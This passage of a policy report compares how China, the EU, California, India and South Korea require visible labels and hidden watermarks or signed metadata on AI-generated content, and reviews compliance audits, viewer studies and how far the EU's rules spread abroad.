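Providers have had time to adjust because the government is deferring investigations and fines during the act's grace period, although the US International Trade Administration notes an exception for serious harm, such as deaths or human-rights violations. Many companies still do not know what the law requires of them. *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026) reported in September that 212 of the 461 online queries to the government's help desk concerned the transparency duty. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026)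 describes two of the changes legislators have proposed. One bill would exempt simple editing help, such as colour correction. Another would require developers to add the hidden mark and the services built on their models to add the visible label.

### One label for every market

The table shows what each set of rules requires for the same files in December 2026.

| Market | Who labels the mayor's picture | Does the dragon need a visible label? | Size | Time on screen in a ten-second video |
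|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Provider, and the platform beside it | Probably | Text at least 5% of the shortest side | At least 2 seconds from the opening frame |
| EU | Deployer | No | Clear, no set size | At the start, and at intervals where possible |
| California | Nobody | No | None | None |
| India | Provider, and large platforms | No | Prominent, no set size | None set |
| South Korea | Provider | No, if it has a hidden mark and the user gets a notice | Recognisable, no set size | All 10 seconds |

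A single global version would have to combine the strictest entry in each column. The provider would put text 52 pixels high on every picture, because China's rules probably cover them all, and would keep the text on screen throughout every video, because South Korea requires that for realistic ones. The label would also need wording for several countries, since China's standard calls for the Chinese word for "generated" or "synthesised", which the EU icon alone would probably not satisfy, and few Europeans can read 生成. The illustrator of a French children's book might then get a picture of a dragon with "AI GENERATED / AI生成" across one corner. No rule in France requires a label there, and the illustrator would probably switch to another generator.

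Companies have avoided this by varying the label by market and by price. The best evidence concerns TikTok's owner, ByteDance. OCPL's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026), from the research group Oxford China Policy Lab, compares three of its services:

- Dreamina, which makes images and video for the Chinese market, puts a visible label on free users' output and gives paying users clean files.
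- Dramart, a service for short videos, directs users to an option without the label and explains the legal requirements there.
- Seedance 2.0, which serves customers overseas, adds no visible label by default.

Article 9 makes an exception that lets users request files without visible labels. It does not mention payment, so Dreamina offers these files as a paid feature. Chinese users can also use a virtual private network (VPN), which hides their location, to reach Seedance and then post unlabelled videos in China.

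Google also chose to vary its visible label by subscription price, though no law required it to. In *Introducing Nano Banana Pro* (2025), the company announced that it would keep a small sparkle symbol on images from free users and subscribers to its cheaper plan, but remove it for subscribers to its most expensive plan, saying that professionals need a clean picture. The sparkle contains neither "AI" nor a word for "generated", so it would not satisfy China's standard or the EU code. When OpenAI launched its video app Sora in September 2025, all the app's videos carried a visible watermark.

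The cheapest way to vary the label by country is probably to add it after the model has made the picture. One model can then serve every market, and a small program adds the right text for the user's country. A company could also label realistic pictures of people and events everywhere, but label fantasy pictures, such as one of a dragon, only in China. That would meet the Indian and South Korean rules and save European deployers some work, but the software would sometimes misjudge which pictures are realistic.

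A visible label is also easy to remove. If the text sits ten pixels above the bottom edge of the mayor's picture, cropping 62 pixels removes the label and only 6 per cent of the image. Trimming two seconds from the start of a video removes a label that meets only the Chinese minimum. South Korea's label lasts for the whole video, so trimming does not remove it, but cropping does.

### Whether platforms comply

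China's rules have the longest enforcement record, and OCPL examined them after nearly ten months. Major platforms had updated their user agreements and announced new labelling functions, but in early June 2026 OCPL still found many clearly generated videos without labels on WeChat and Rednote, a social network. Platforms also mislabel human work. Digital artists complained that Rednote and others had marked their art as possibly AI-made, and some livestreamed themselves drawing to prove otherwise.

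The official figures are large but hard to interpret. China's internet regulator reported that one campaign removed 960,000 pieces of problematic content in two months, but not all of it was unlabelled AI content. OCPL compares this with the more than 130 million videos uploaded to the Chinese internet every day and concludes that the campaign dealt with only a small part of the problem. That is probably right, but the comparison is weak evidence for it because nobody knows how many of those videos were generated or lacked a label. Rednote reported nearly 150,000 fake posts made with AI between January and April 2026, a figure that is hard to interpret for the same reason. Posting a known set of generated videos and counting how many received a label would give a better measure.

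The publication Indicator ran such a test outside China for *Tech platforms promised to label AI content. They're not delivering* (2025). Its journalists posted 516 generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms labelled only about 30 per cent of them. The EU and Indian duties did not yet apply, so the test shows what platforms did under their own promises. Repeating it in India, where large platforms now have to check what users upload, would give a first idea of whether a legal duty makes a difference.

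South Korea has no equivalent duty for platforms. *AI 생성물 표시, 유통 플랫폼 책임은 공백…”별도 법률로 규율해야* (홍, 2026) reported in November that a lawyer at a policy seminar argued that this leaves a gap where generated content spreads, and that a separate law should fill it. Shin & Kim add that the act gives no basis for penalising an ordinary user who removes the label. If someone crops the label out of the mayor's picture and reposts it in Seoul, the provider has already met its duty, and the act places none on anyone else.

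### What labels do to viewers

The code's drafters intend the label to inform people about a picture's origin, not about whether they can trust it, but viewers take it as information about both. In *Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* (2025), Wittenberg, Epstein, Péloquin-Skulski and colleagues showed 7,579 Americans social media posts with AI-generated content that had circulated widely. Some participants saw a label about how the content was made, and others saw one about its potential to mislead. Every label reduced belief in the post's claim, but labels that only disclosed the use of AI had little effect on whether people said they would engage with the post, for example by sharing it.

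Labels also reduce belief in true content. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) tested labels on news headlines with 4,976 people in the United States and the UK. Participants rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or a machine had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline "false". This is a drawback of the Chinese approach, since a museum's accurate reconstruction of a Roman street would carry the same label as the mayor in the flood.

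These results seem to conflict with those of Gallegos and colleagues, who found that an AI label did not change how persuasive policy messages were. The difference is probably that readers can weigh the arguments in a policy message whoever wrote them, while a picture of a flood stops being evidence that the flood happened once viewers know that software made it. Labels should therefore matter more for realistic pictures and videos than for opinion pieces, which supports India's decision to leave text out.

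In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026), Clark and Lewandowsky ran three experiments with 175 to 275 participants each. Participants watched a deepfake in which someone appeared to confess to a crime or other wrongdoing, and some first read a warning that the video was fake. The warning reduced the video's influence, but many people still relied on the confession when judging guilt, including some who believed the warning. If voters respond similarly, a clearly visible label on a fake video of a mayor would reduce the damage to her but not prevent it entirely.

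Labels may also affect how people treat images that lack them. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear, Collins and Rand, 2020) reports a similar effect for fact-checkers' warnings on headlines. When no headlines carried warnings, participants said they would consider sharing 29.8 per cent of the false ones. When some false headlines carried warnings, the figure fell to 16.1 per cent for those but rose to 36.2 per cent for false headlines without warnings, apparently because people assumed that someone had checked them. The warnings were about falsehood, so AI labels may have a weaker effect of this kind.

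If the effect carries over, rules that leave many fakes unlabelled could make those fakes more convincing. In the EU, the campaign group's picture of the mayor would carry an icon but the joker's identical picture would not, so viewers used to the icon might mistake the joker's version for a photograph. China's wider duty would avoid this only if platforms caught nearly every unlabelled file, and OCPL's findings suggest they are far from doing so.

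## Hidden marks in generated content

Cropping a picture can remove its visible label, and people who see the cropped copy may not suspect that AI made it. The EU, California and China therefore also require generators to add a hidden mark that software can read. The mark can be metadata, which is descriptive data stored in the file, or a watermark, which is a signal embedded in the pixels, sound or words. Metadata and watermarks fail in different ways, so it matters which one a law requires.

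### Signed metadata

Anyone with free software can change ordinary metadata, such as the camera model and date in a photo file. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that Microsoft helped to found, publishes an open standard that makes such changes detectable. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan et al., 2026), a Microsoft report, describes how the standard works.

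1. The generator writes a record, called a manifest, of which AI system made the picture and when.
2. It computes a hash of the picture, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters even one pixel, and adds the hash to the manifest.
3. The company signs the manifest with a secret key and attaches a certificate that identifies it as the signer.
4. Software that opens the file recomputes the hash, checks the signature, and looks for the certificate on a list of trusted signers.

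The signature no longer matches if someone edits the manifest to claim that a camera took the picture, and moving the manifest to a different picture breaks the match with the hash. An editing program can add a new manifest and keep the old one, so the file contains a record of its history. Some Nikon, Leica and Canon cameras use the same standard to sign real photographs.

A valid signature shows who signed the record and that nobody has changed it since. It does not prove that the record is true, so whether viewers believe it depends on how far they trust the signer.

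Signed metadata is hard to forge but easy to lose. A screenshot copies the pixels but not the metadata. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) points out that social media platforms often strip metadata from uploads to save bandwidth and protect privacy. A stripped file looks the same as one that never had a manifest.

### Watermarks in images

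A simple image watermark can use a secret pattern that assigns +1 or −1 at random to each pixel. For example, an image might have 1,048,576 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 255. The generator adds the pattern to the image, and nobody notices because no pixel's brightness changes by more than one step.

To find the watermark, the detector multiplies each pixel's difference from the picture's average brightness by the pattern's value at that pixel, then averages the results. In an unmarked picture, the positive and negative products nearly cancel out. If brightness has a standard deviation of 50, the average will typically be within about 0.05 of zero. In the marked picture it will be close to 1, about 20 times further from zero. If someone crops away three quarters of the marked picture, the average will still be about 10 times further from zero than is typical for an unmarked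 picture of the same size, provided the detector can work out which part of the pattern remains. With several patterns, the watermark can also carry an identification number.

Real systems are more elaborate because this pattern consists only of fine detail, which is lost when a picture is compressed. Some use neural networks trained to hide a signal that survives compression. Others put a pattern into the random noise that an image generator starts from, so that the pattern shapes the whole picture.

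Watermarks usually survive resizing and screenshots, but a determined attacker can remove them. Young and colleagues cite research in which watermarks were removed almost perfectly with little loss of quality, and other work in which AI image editing broke watermarks designed to survive ordinary distortion. A public detector helps attackers because they can keep altering a picture until the detector stops finding the mark.

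### Watermarks in text

A text watermark has to work through the choice of words. Language models write one token (a word or part of one) at a time. *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* (Souverain, 2025) describes the best-known method. Before each token, the software uses the previous one to split the model's vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list, then makes the green tokens slightly more likely. Readers don't notice the change, but a detector that knows the splitting rule can count the green tokens.

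Suppose the lists are equally long and the model writes 200 tokens, about 150 English words. An unmarked text would contain about 100 green tokens, give or take seven. If the marked text contains 140, chance would produce at least that many less than once in 100 million texts. In a text of only 50 tokens, chance would produce at least the same share of green tokens about once in 300 texts, which is far too often to justify accusing anyone of using AI.

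Rewording weakens the signal quickly. If a student changes the 200-token text until only 115 tokens are green, about one unmarked text in 50 would score as high by chance. The method also fails where the model has little choice of words. After "the capital of France is", only one word makes sense, so boosting green tokens either does nothing or produces a mistake. Code and lists of facts have the same problem.

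### Linking metadata and watermarks

Metadata can hold a detailed record but rarely survives copying, while a watermark is more likely to survive but holds little information. Young and colleagues therefore recommend linking them. The watermark carries an identification number, and the company stores a copy of the signed metadata record, called a manifest, under that number. If a social network strips the metadata from a picture, software can read the number from the pixels and retrieve the manifest.

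Companies can also store a fingerprint, a short code computed from a picture's content that stays much the same after small edits. Software compares new pictures with the stored codes. The fingerprint adds nothing to the picture, so nobody can strip it out, but different pictures sometimes have similar codes. Young and colleagues consider fingerprinting suitable for manual investigations but not for automatic public answers.

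### Three sets of rules

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that software can detect them. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. Since 2 December 2026 the duty has also covered generators that were on sale before August.

The Act's preamble lists possible techniques, including watermarks, metadata and fingerprints, without requiring any of them. Bontcheva and colleagues concluded that no single technique currently meets the four criteria for most content, so companies that sign the voluntary EU code add both signed, time-stamped metadata and an invisible watermark. Text in an email or chat window has nowhere to store metadata, so a watermark is enough. Very short text needs no mark, but free text longer than 200 tokens does. A PDF or Word file can hold metadata, so it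 needs both layers. A signatory can use another technique, even a single one, if it can prove to the authorities that it works at least as well.

In California, SB 1000 requires a hidden mark in images, video and audio. According to the text on CalMatters, the mark must include a unique identifier and identify the provider, the system and its version, the date and time, and whether the system created or altered the content. The provider can put this information in the file or on a permanent web page that the mark links to. Text is exempt, as are small changes such as cropping, resizing and colour correction.

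California requires the hidden mark to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", to the extent technically feasible, but does not prescribe metadata or a watermark. Plain metadata would probably not meet that test, so a cautious provider would add a watermark in California too.

China's national standard, as translated by Geopolitechs, requires a file's metadata to include a field whose name contains "AIGC", short for AI-generated content. The field records whether the content is AI-made, who produced and distributed it, and the number each of them assigned to it. The standard allows watermarks but does not require them. Text copied from a chat window has no file metadata, so the standard does not require a hidden mark in it.

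| | EU, under the code | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Images, video, audio, text | Images, video, audio | Files of any kind |
| Metadata | Signed and time-stamped | Not prescribed, but must fit industry standards | "AIGC" field, signature optional |
| Watermark | Required, except in very short text | Not prescribed, but the mark must be very hard to remove | Optional |
| Required information | Whether AI made or changed the content | Provider, system, time, identifier, created or altered | AI status, producer, distributor, and each one's number |
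| Provider's checking tool | Free | Free | None in the standard |

Both checking tools are free, with different conditions. Under the code, a company with fewer than a million monthly users can charge people who make very large numbers of requests, but not journalists, researchers or regulators. It must delete uploaded files right after checking them and give the user a signed copy of the result on request. California requires a tool that accepts either a file or a web link and that other software can call directly. Morrison Foerster notes that a provider can now meet this requirement by pointing users to a qualifying third-party tool.

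The Californian tool only has to recognise the provider's own content. Someone who finds the mayor's picture online does not know which generator made it, so she might have to upload it to dozens of tools. To address this, the code requires signatories to make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027. They can adopt a common way to query one another's detectors, add a public signal to the file that shows which detector to use, or use a shared detector.

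### One file that satisfies all three

The company can put the same set of marks in every picture. For the mayor's picture, made at 14:32 on 5 December 2026, the file could contain these entries, with invented names:

| Where | Entry | Value | Needed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed manifest | Origin | Created by a generative AI system | EU, California |
| Signed manifest | Provider | Example Images | California |
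| Signed manifest | System and version | ExampleGen 4.1 | California |
| Signed manifest | Time and date | 14:32:07 UTC, 5 December 2026 | California, and the EU as a signed time-stamp |
| Signed manifest | Identifier | 7f3a91c2e8d04b6f | California |
| AIGC field | Label | 1 (AI-generated) | China |
| AIGC field | ContentProducer | Example Images | China |
| AIGC field | ProduceID | 7f3a91c2e8d04b6f | China |
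| AIGC field | ReservedCode1 | Code protecting the field against changes | Optional |
| AIGC field | ContentPropagator | Example Images | China |
| AIGC field | PropagateID | 7f3a91c2e8d04b6f | China |
| AIGC field | ReservedCode2 | Empty | Left for the distributor |
| Pixels | Watermark | 7f3a91c2e8d04b6f | EU, and probably California |

The same identifier appears in all three places, so the company needs only one database. The distributor entries initially match the producer's because nobody else has distributed the picture yet. When a user uploads the picture to a Chinese platform, the platform can enter its own name and number. The label can also be 2, for content that may be AI-generated, or 3, for content that a platform suspects is AI-generated.

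The company has to embed the watermark first because this changes the pixels, then add any visible label and the AIGC field, and sign the manifest last. If it signed first, each later step would change the file and the signature check would fail.

The file satisfies all three sets of rules while disclosing little more to the viewer than any one of them requires. The extra metadata is tiny, and viewers don't see it. A single global version is therefore much more practical for hidden marks than for visible labels, which would, for example, put Chinese text on a French picture book.

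### Where the rules could conflict

China's standard allows only one copy of the hidden label in a file's metadata, while the code requires signatories to make their best efforts to keep existing metadata marks when a user uploads a file for editing. If a user uploads a picture from another Chinese generator and asks the company's software to add a boat, the file already has one AIGC field, and the company must also record its own work.

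The company can probably avoid the conflict by replacing the old AIGC field with its own and noting the first producer in the history section of the signed manifest. The code allows companies to replace metadata when necessary to keep the information accurate. A Chinese regulator might still count the manifest as a second hidden label, since it also identifies the picture as AI-made, but this seems unlikely because the standard defines the label's format as the AIGC field. If a regulator did so, the company could leave the manifest out of files for Chinese users and rely on the watermark to retrieve it.

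When a Chinese platform writes its name into the AIGC field as a distributor, it changes the file, and a C2PA check may then report that somebody has tampered with the picture. The company that signs the picture can leave the AIGC field out of the hash, but the signature then no longer protects that field. ReservedCode1 is meant to hold a code that protects it, but a company that uses it has to explain its method to anyone who wants to check the code.

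Identifiers can also reveal who made a picture. If the company numbered files by customer, such as 48213-0007 for customer 48213's seventh picture, anyone could see that two anonymous pictures came from the same person. A random identifier avoids that, but if the company can match it to an account in its own logs, EU data protection law probably treats it as personal data. California bars the checking tool from showing personal information unless the person has expressly agreed, and the code tells signatories to keep private details out of the marks. None of the three regimes requires the user's name in the file, so the rules are compatible if the company designs its numbering carefully.

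Models with downloadable weights are much harder to fit into these rules. Separate software often adds the marks after the model has made the picture, and anyone running the model on their own computer can delete that step. These users also cannot sign the manifest securely, because they would need a copy of the secret key.

The AI Act's marking duty covers open-source systems, but it falls on whoever turns the model into an app or website, not on a developer that only publishes weights. The code encourages model developers to build the watermark into the model. For metadata marks, an open-source signatory only has to warn users in its documentation not to remove them.

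California goes further. If a provider knows that a licensee has changed a system so that it no longer complies, the provider has 72 hours to end the licence or tell the licensee about the problem. The licensee then has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it, and to report which it did. The earlier version of the rule relied on revoking licences, but developers usually cannot revoke open-source licences, so the option to give notice is an improvement.

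From January 2027, California also bars websites that host generative systems for download from knowingly offering one whose marks are not permanent or very hard to remove. CalMatters' *AB 853* (2025) describes that rule and a duty on large platforms to detect and show standard provenance data, including whether AI made the content. Read strictly, the rule would exclude most open image models, because users can switch off the marking. A host might argue that the rule concerns the marks a system adds in its published form, and courts have not settled this. A model could therefore be lawful to publish in the EU with a note in its documentation but risky to host for Californians.

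Researchers are working on marks built into a model's weights. Souverain describes one approach that trains a second model on the watermarked output of the first, and another that makes small random changes to selected weights. Either would make the mark harder to switch off, but retraining the model may weaken it.

### What companies have done

Before the duties began, Rijsbosch and colleagues studied 50 widely used image generators. They made at least two pictures with each, one of "a PhD student" and one deepfake, usually of Donald Trump at McDonald's. They searched the files' metadata, ran the available watermark detectors and read the companies' documentation. Nineteen of the 50 systems, or 38 per cent, used a hidden mark, and five of those marked only some of their pictures.

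Eight of the ten systems from companies that ran their own models marked their pictures, compared with 11 of the other 40, most of which were built on somebody else's model. Twelve systems used metadata and eight used a watermark. Only Google's Gemini used both, and the audit does not list its metadata as the signed C2PA kind. Almost no system would therefore have met the standard the code later set. The audit may have missed watermarks that had no public detector, so the number of systems using them was probably somewhat higher.

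The audit also found that watermarks can be lost when one company builds on another's model. Many services use open models from Stability AI and Black Forest Labs, which publish a watermark with some of those models. The audit found that watermark in a few of these services but not in many others. None of the five popular open models tested directly on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, produced a detectable mark.

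Companies' commitments have grown since then. The European Commission (2026) reported that about 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. By 18 November there were 266, but only 103 had signed the section on hidden marks. The others had signed only the section for organisations that publish generated content. Of the ten companies with their own models in the 2025 audit, only Google and OpenAI were on the November list, with Midjourney, xAI, Adobe and Stability AI among those missing.

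Companies that have not signed still have to mark their output. Signing mainly makes supervision more predictable, because enforcement for signatories will focus on whether they follow the code, according to the European Commission's *How to sign the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026). The list of signatories therefore shows which companies have accepted the two-layer design, but it is little evidence of whether the others use it.

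In *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, Massin (2026) names Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI as partners in using the same watermark, Google's SynthID. She also warns that overlapping labels and legal disclosures could confuse the people they are meant to help. The warning applies more to visible labels than to hidden marks, which people see only if a platform or tool displays them.

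Compliance in California started badly. *California, European Union Enact Laws Requiring Embedded Data on AI-Generated Images* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that the first duties took effect on 2 August 2026, the same day as the EU's, after State Senator Josh Becker had worked with EU lawmakers. Sixteen days later, *California's AI labeling law takes effect, testing compliance with missing detection tools* (Gonzalez, 2026) reported gaps in the tools that companies had to provide. SB 1000 followed six weeks after that, allowing third-party tools and barring lawsuits over earlier conduct that the new text permits. Some providers that had no tool of their own in August may therefore never face a penalty.

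A hidden mark informs the public only if somebody reads it, so auditing generators alone is not enough. In Indicator's 2025 test, platforms labelled only about 30 per cent of generated posts. Rijsbosch and colleagues published their detection software, so a researcher could repeat their audit of 50 systems, post the output on the platforms Indicator tested, and find out at which step marks disappear. The best time would be after January, when California's duties for large platforms begin.

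### Removal and false marks

Engineers cannot meet a legal requirement that a mark be "permanent". Young and colleagues state that no method is foolproof and expect advanced attackers, such as those working for governments, to defeat signed metadata, watermarks and fingerprints. Fraudsters are among the people most likely to try to remove a mark because they have the strongest motive.

Most people who share a generated picture, though, only take a screenshot or upload it to a site that compresses it, and a good watermark usually survives that. The code requires marks to withstand compression, cropping, screenshots, and printing and scanning, as far as feasible, and separately requires companies to assess deliberate attacks. Hidden marks can therefore help platforms label ordinary generated pictures but cannot show that an unmarked picture is real.

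Misleading marks may be the more serious danger. Suppose a journalist photographs a real flood, and someone who wants to discredit her uses an AI editor to remove a bird from the photo. The editor correctly marks the file as altered by AI, and the person posts it as proof that the flood was fake. Young and colleagues call this a reversal attack and recommend that checking tools show which parts of the picture were edited. The code encourages companies to record the kind of edit, such as removing an object, but does not require it. Requiring this record would take little effort and would protect the journalist better than a stronger watermark.

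Young and colleagues also suggest showing the public only high-confidence results, meaning a valid signed manifest or one recovered through a watermark, and leaving weaker signals to investigators. Many generated pictures would then get no result, but this seems the better choice for public tools because a false claim that a real photograph is generated is hard to undo.

### Text quality and languages

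Watermarking text changes which words a model picks, which could make its writing worse. The effect depends on how strongly the software favours green tokens, and a weaker preference requires a longer text for reliable detection. Souverain describes methods that leave the overall probabilities of the model's output unchanged, so quality need not suffer much. Robustness is the harder problem, since rewording weakens every method to some degree. Souverain compared the main families of text watermarks with the AI Act's four criteria and found that none yet satisfied all of them.

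Companies also have commercial reasons to avoid text watermarks. OpenAI reportedly left ChatGPT's text unmarked in 2024, partly because marking might have reduced use, according to *AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya et al., 2026). The paper, a study of 49 American and EU policy documents, concludes that providers are unlikely to adopt such marks without outside pressure. By signing the code, OpenAI has now committed to watermarking free text longer than 200 tokens in the EU. California and China do not require this, so text is the only kind of content for which companies have a clear reason to build a regional version.

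Detection may also work better for some people than for others. Nemecek, Zafar and colleagues (2026) reviewed seven major watermark benchmarks in *Who Gets Flagged?* and found that only one, for audio, reported results by language or population group. That benchmark covered 25 languages and found that, under certain distortions, detectors falsely reported a watermark more often in women's speech than in men's. The review found no published test of whether detection of image watermarks varies with the people or culture shown.

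The evidence on text is stronger. When native and non-native English speakers used the same permitted AI help with their essays, the AI changed more words in the non-native speakers' essays. Those essays therefore carried a stronger watermark and were more likely to be flagged as AI-written. A university that treated the detector's result as proof of cheating would be more likely to punish non-native speakers, even though both groups had followed the same rules.

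Translation causes the opposite error, where the detector misses marked text. With the common methods, detection falls close to chance after translation because the new words no longer follow the green list. The code lists repeated translation among the changes that marks should survive where feasible, but marks made with these methods usually don't. This matters especially in the EU, which has 24 official languages. A company could measure the detector's error rates in each language and set a separate threshold for each. Correcting for a writer's background is harder because the detector would have to know who wrote the text.

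The code partly accounts for these weaknesses. It lets companies restrict text detectors to verified experts, such as regulators, journalists and researchers, until the detectors improve. It also requires tests on varied content but does not expressly require separate results by language. Requiring them would expose the gaps between languages before schools and employers start to rely on the detectors.

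### The cost for small providers

California's transparency rules used to cover only generators with more than a million monthly users. SB 1000 removed that threshold, so a hobbyist with a public image generator and 300 users now has the same duties as Google. Each day without a hidden mark is a separate violation with a $5,000 penalty, so 30 days could cost the hobbyist $150,000.

A large company can spread the cost of a watermark and a checking tool over millions of users, while a small one must meet the same requirements with a handful of staff. The code therefore promises simpler ways to comply for smaller companies and allows every signatory to use marks, tools and test results from suppliers. About half of the organisations that had signed by July were small, recently founded companies, which suggests that the code did not deter them. However, several of them sell marking or detection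 tools and so have a commercial interest in the rules.

The cheapest arrangement is for the company that makes the model to add the watermark and run the detector, so that a hobbyist who rents access gets both. In the 2025 audit, marks often vanished when one company built on another's model, which suggests that this does not happen automatically. A hobbyist should check a generated file with the supplier's detector before launch, because both laws hold the hobbyist responsible if the mark is missing.

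## Which countries' rules spread, and how

Transparency rules can change AI systems in countries that never adopted them. A company that puts a hidden mark in every picture its AI system generates, because the EU and California require one, also marks pictures for users in countries with no such rule. In 2012, the legal scholar Anu Bradford described how EU rules spread abroad and called this the Brussels effect. The effect is de facto when companies choose to apply EU rules worldwide, and de jure when other countries copy the rules into their own law.

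### Bradford's conditions

*Brussels Defect Instead of Brussels Effect* (Kullas, Küsters and Spiegelhalter, 2026) summarises the five conditions under which Bradford expects EU rules to spread. The EU needs a large market, the capacity to enforce its rules, and stricter rules than other places. Companies must be unable to escape the rules by moving, and making a separate version of a product for Europe must be costly. Transparency duties meet some of these conditions much better than others.

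The EU has about 450 million consumers, so few companies with paying customers there want to leave. The market matters less to a company that earns little from it, as DeepSeek's withdrawal of a free app from Italian stores suggests.

A company that breaks the GDPR's transparency duties risks a fine of up to 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover. But Czerniawski (2024), as summarised in AI World's *Notable AI Research Papers* (2026), found that authorities have persistently struggled to enforce the GDPR outside the EU, and argued that the AI Act faces similar limits. The risk to a foreign company with no European office or assets is therefore smaller than the maximum fine suggests.

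Transparency duties fit the theory worst on strictness, because the EU's rules are often not the strictest. American lenders have had to give reasons for refusals since the 1970s, China sets a minimum size for visible labels, New York sets how often chatbots must give notices, and California requires more information in a hidden mark than the EU does. A company that built only to EU rules would fall short in all of these places. The political scientist David Vogel had already described a "California effect" in 1995, after the state's strict car-emission rules spread to the rest of the United States.

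Companies cannot escape transparency duties by moving their headquarters, because the duties follow the users. A company that objects has to leave the market.

The last condition is the hardest for software to meet. A factory may need a second production line to make a second version of a machine, but a website can easily show different text to visitors from different countries. Suppose an image service has 200,000 subscribers outside the strictest market, each paying €120 a year, and a separate version for that market would cost €150,000 a year to maintain. Applying the strict rule everywhere is cheaper if it drives away fewer than 1,250 of those subscribers, or about 0.6 per cent. Hardly anyone would cancel over a hidden mark. But if a visible label drove away 2 per cent, the company would lose €480,000 a year and would do better to build the regional version.

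The table applies the same comparison to five duties. The entries are judgments rather than measurements.

| Duty | Cost of applying it in other markets | Cost of a regional version | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that a chatbot is a machine | Very low | Low, but more than the notice | One notice everywhere |
| Hidden mark in images and video | Very low | Moderate | One set of marks everywhere |
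| Visible label on images and video | Lost customers | Low, as software adds the label last | Regional versions |
| Explanation of a refused loan | Some exposure of the model's weights | Low, as letters already differ by country | Shared software, regional letters |
| Instructions and technical documentation | Low once written | Low | Reused where customers or regulators ask |

Companies can cheaply make different versions of their software for different countries, so they will probably choose to follow a transparency rule outside the place that requires it only when doing so costs them almost nothing. If so, the least demanding rules will spread most, which is the opposite of what EU lawmakers hope for.

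### Legal reach and copying by legislators

Some foreign companies follow EU rules because the law requires them to. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* distinguishes the rules' direct legal reach from voluntary adoption, copying by legislators and other kinds of influence. The AI Act binds a foreign provider that sells its system in the EU, and can bind one whose system produces output that people use there. Such a provider's compliance is therefore evidence of a de facto Brussels effect only if the provider also changes what it offers outside the EU.

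Legislators readily copied the GDPR. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, names California's privacy act of 2018 and Brazil's data protection law among the laws the GDPR inspired. Governments had reason to copy it because they wanted personal data to keep flowing between their countries and Europe.

Other countries have copied the AI Act much less. In 2025 CEPA, a Washington think tank, found that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks, though Canada's bill had already died. It also found that Peru had passed two laws that echoed the Act but probably lacked the means to enforce them. The UK, Japan, Australia, New Zealand and Singapore preferred lighter rules, and Switzerland planned targeted changes to existing laws. Norway was adopting the Act itself, but it takes over most EU market law by treaty, so this is weak evidence that the Act's approach persuades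 other countries. In December 2025, Vietnam passed a law that, like the Act, sorts AI systems by risk.

CEPA cites scholars who attribute the lack of copies to the Act's complexity, or to the EU legislating before governments had agreed on what to regulate. Meeting the Act's pre-launch duties is also expensive. Almada writes in *The EU AI Act in a Global Perspective* that the Act relies on particular EU institutions and reflects compromises among European politicians. A country without Europe's network of certification bodies can't adopt the text just by translating it. Almada still expects the Act to be influential, though perhaps less so than the GDPR. CEPA suggests that one AI disaster could make governments want a ready-made law.

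Laws that share ideas can still require different products. South Korea borrowed the EU's language of risk and transparency but left out the EU's mandatory checks before launch, and its rule on labelling realistic videos is stricter than the EU's. A developer subject to both laws has to build two versions of its product, or one that meets the stricter rule on each point.

### Standards and networks of regulators

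Technical standards can spread a rule even if no other country copies the law. A law may require a hidden mark that software can read, but engineers need an agreed format for it. If several countries accept the same format, a company can build to it once. C2PA's signed metadata comes closest to such a shared format for generated images, since it helps companies meet both the EU code and California's law.

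The EU has more experience spreading its rules through standards than by any other route. Kullas and colleagues cite research showing that the Eurasian Economic Union, a trade bloc that includes Russia and Kazakhstan, adopted 5,830 product standards identical to the EU's. For AI, the EU decides that a standard must exist, but outsiders can also influence what it contains. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* points out that European standards bodies work closely with international ones, so foreign companies and governments can help shape the standards that the Act relies on.

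Standards can also divide markets. China's "AIGC" field can be stored in the same file as signed metadata, but future standards may not be as easy to combine.

Regulators also learn from each other through networks such as the device regulators' forum, whose shared principles are not binding. Crum thinks this kind of exchange describes AI regulation better than the Brussels effect does. In what political scientists call experimentalist governance, governments face a problem that none of them knows how to solve. Each tries its own rules, watches the others' results and copies selectively. Crum argues that AI's risks are too uncertain for any government to have a finished template, and that the AI Act leaves much to be worked out later. *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise finds the Brussels effect less apparent for AI than for e-commerce and social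 media.

Crum's argument is a forecast based on the nature of AI and the text of the Act, written before most of the Act's duties applied. It also explains convergence on aims better than convergence on details. For example, bank supervisors borrowed one another's definition of a model, but American supervisors then excluded generative AI while Singapore's included it.

### Companies that cite the AI Act

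The broadest evidence on companies comes from the Thomson Reuters Foundation's *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026), written with UNESCO. The project used a language model to search the public documents of 2,972 mostly large companies, and counted a practice only if the documents clearly mentioned it. Staff checked at least 10 per cent of the sample, and companies could correct their entries.

Hajdari, in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules from Washington to Tokyo*, reported the study's finding that 47 per cent of the companies citing the AI Act are headquartered outside the EU. That share sounds large because few companies in the study cite the Act.

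| Group | Share of the group above | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| All companies in the sample | | 2,972 |
| Publicly follow a named AI governance framework | 13% | 386 |
| Cite the AI Act | 53% | 205 |
| Have headquarters outside the EU | 47% | 96 |

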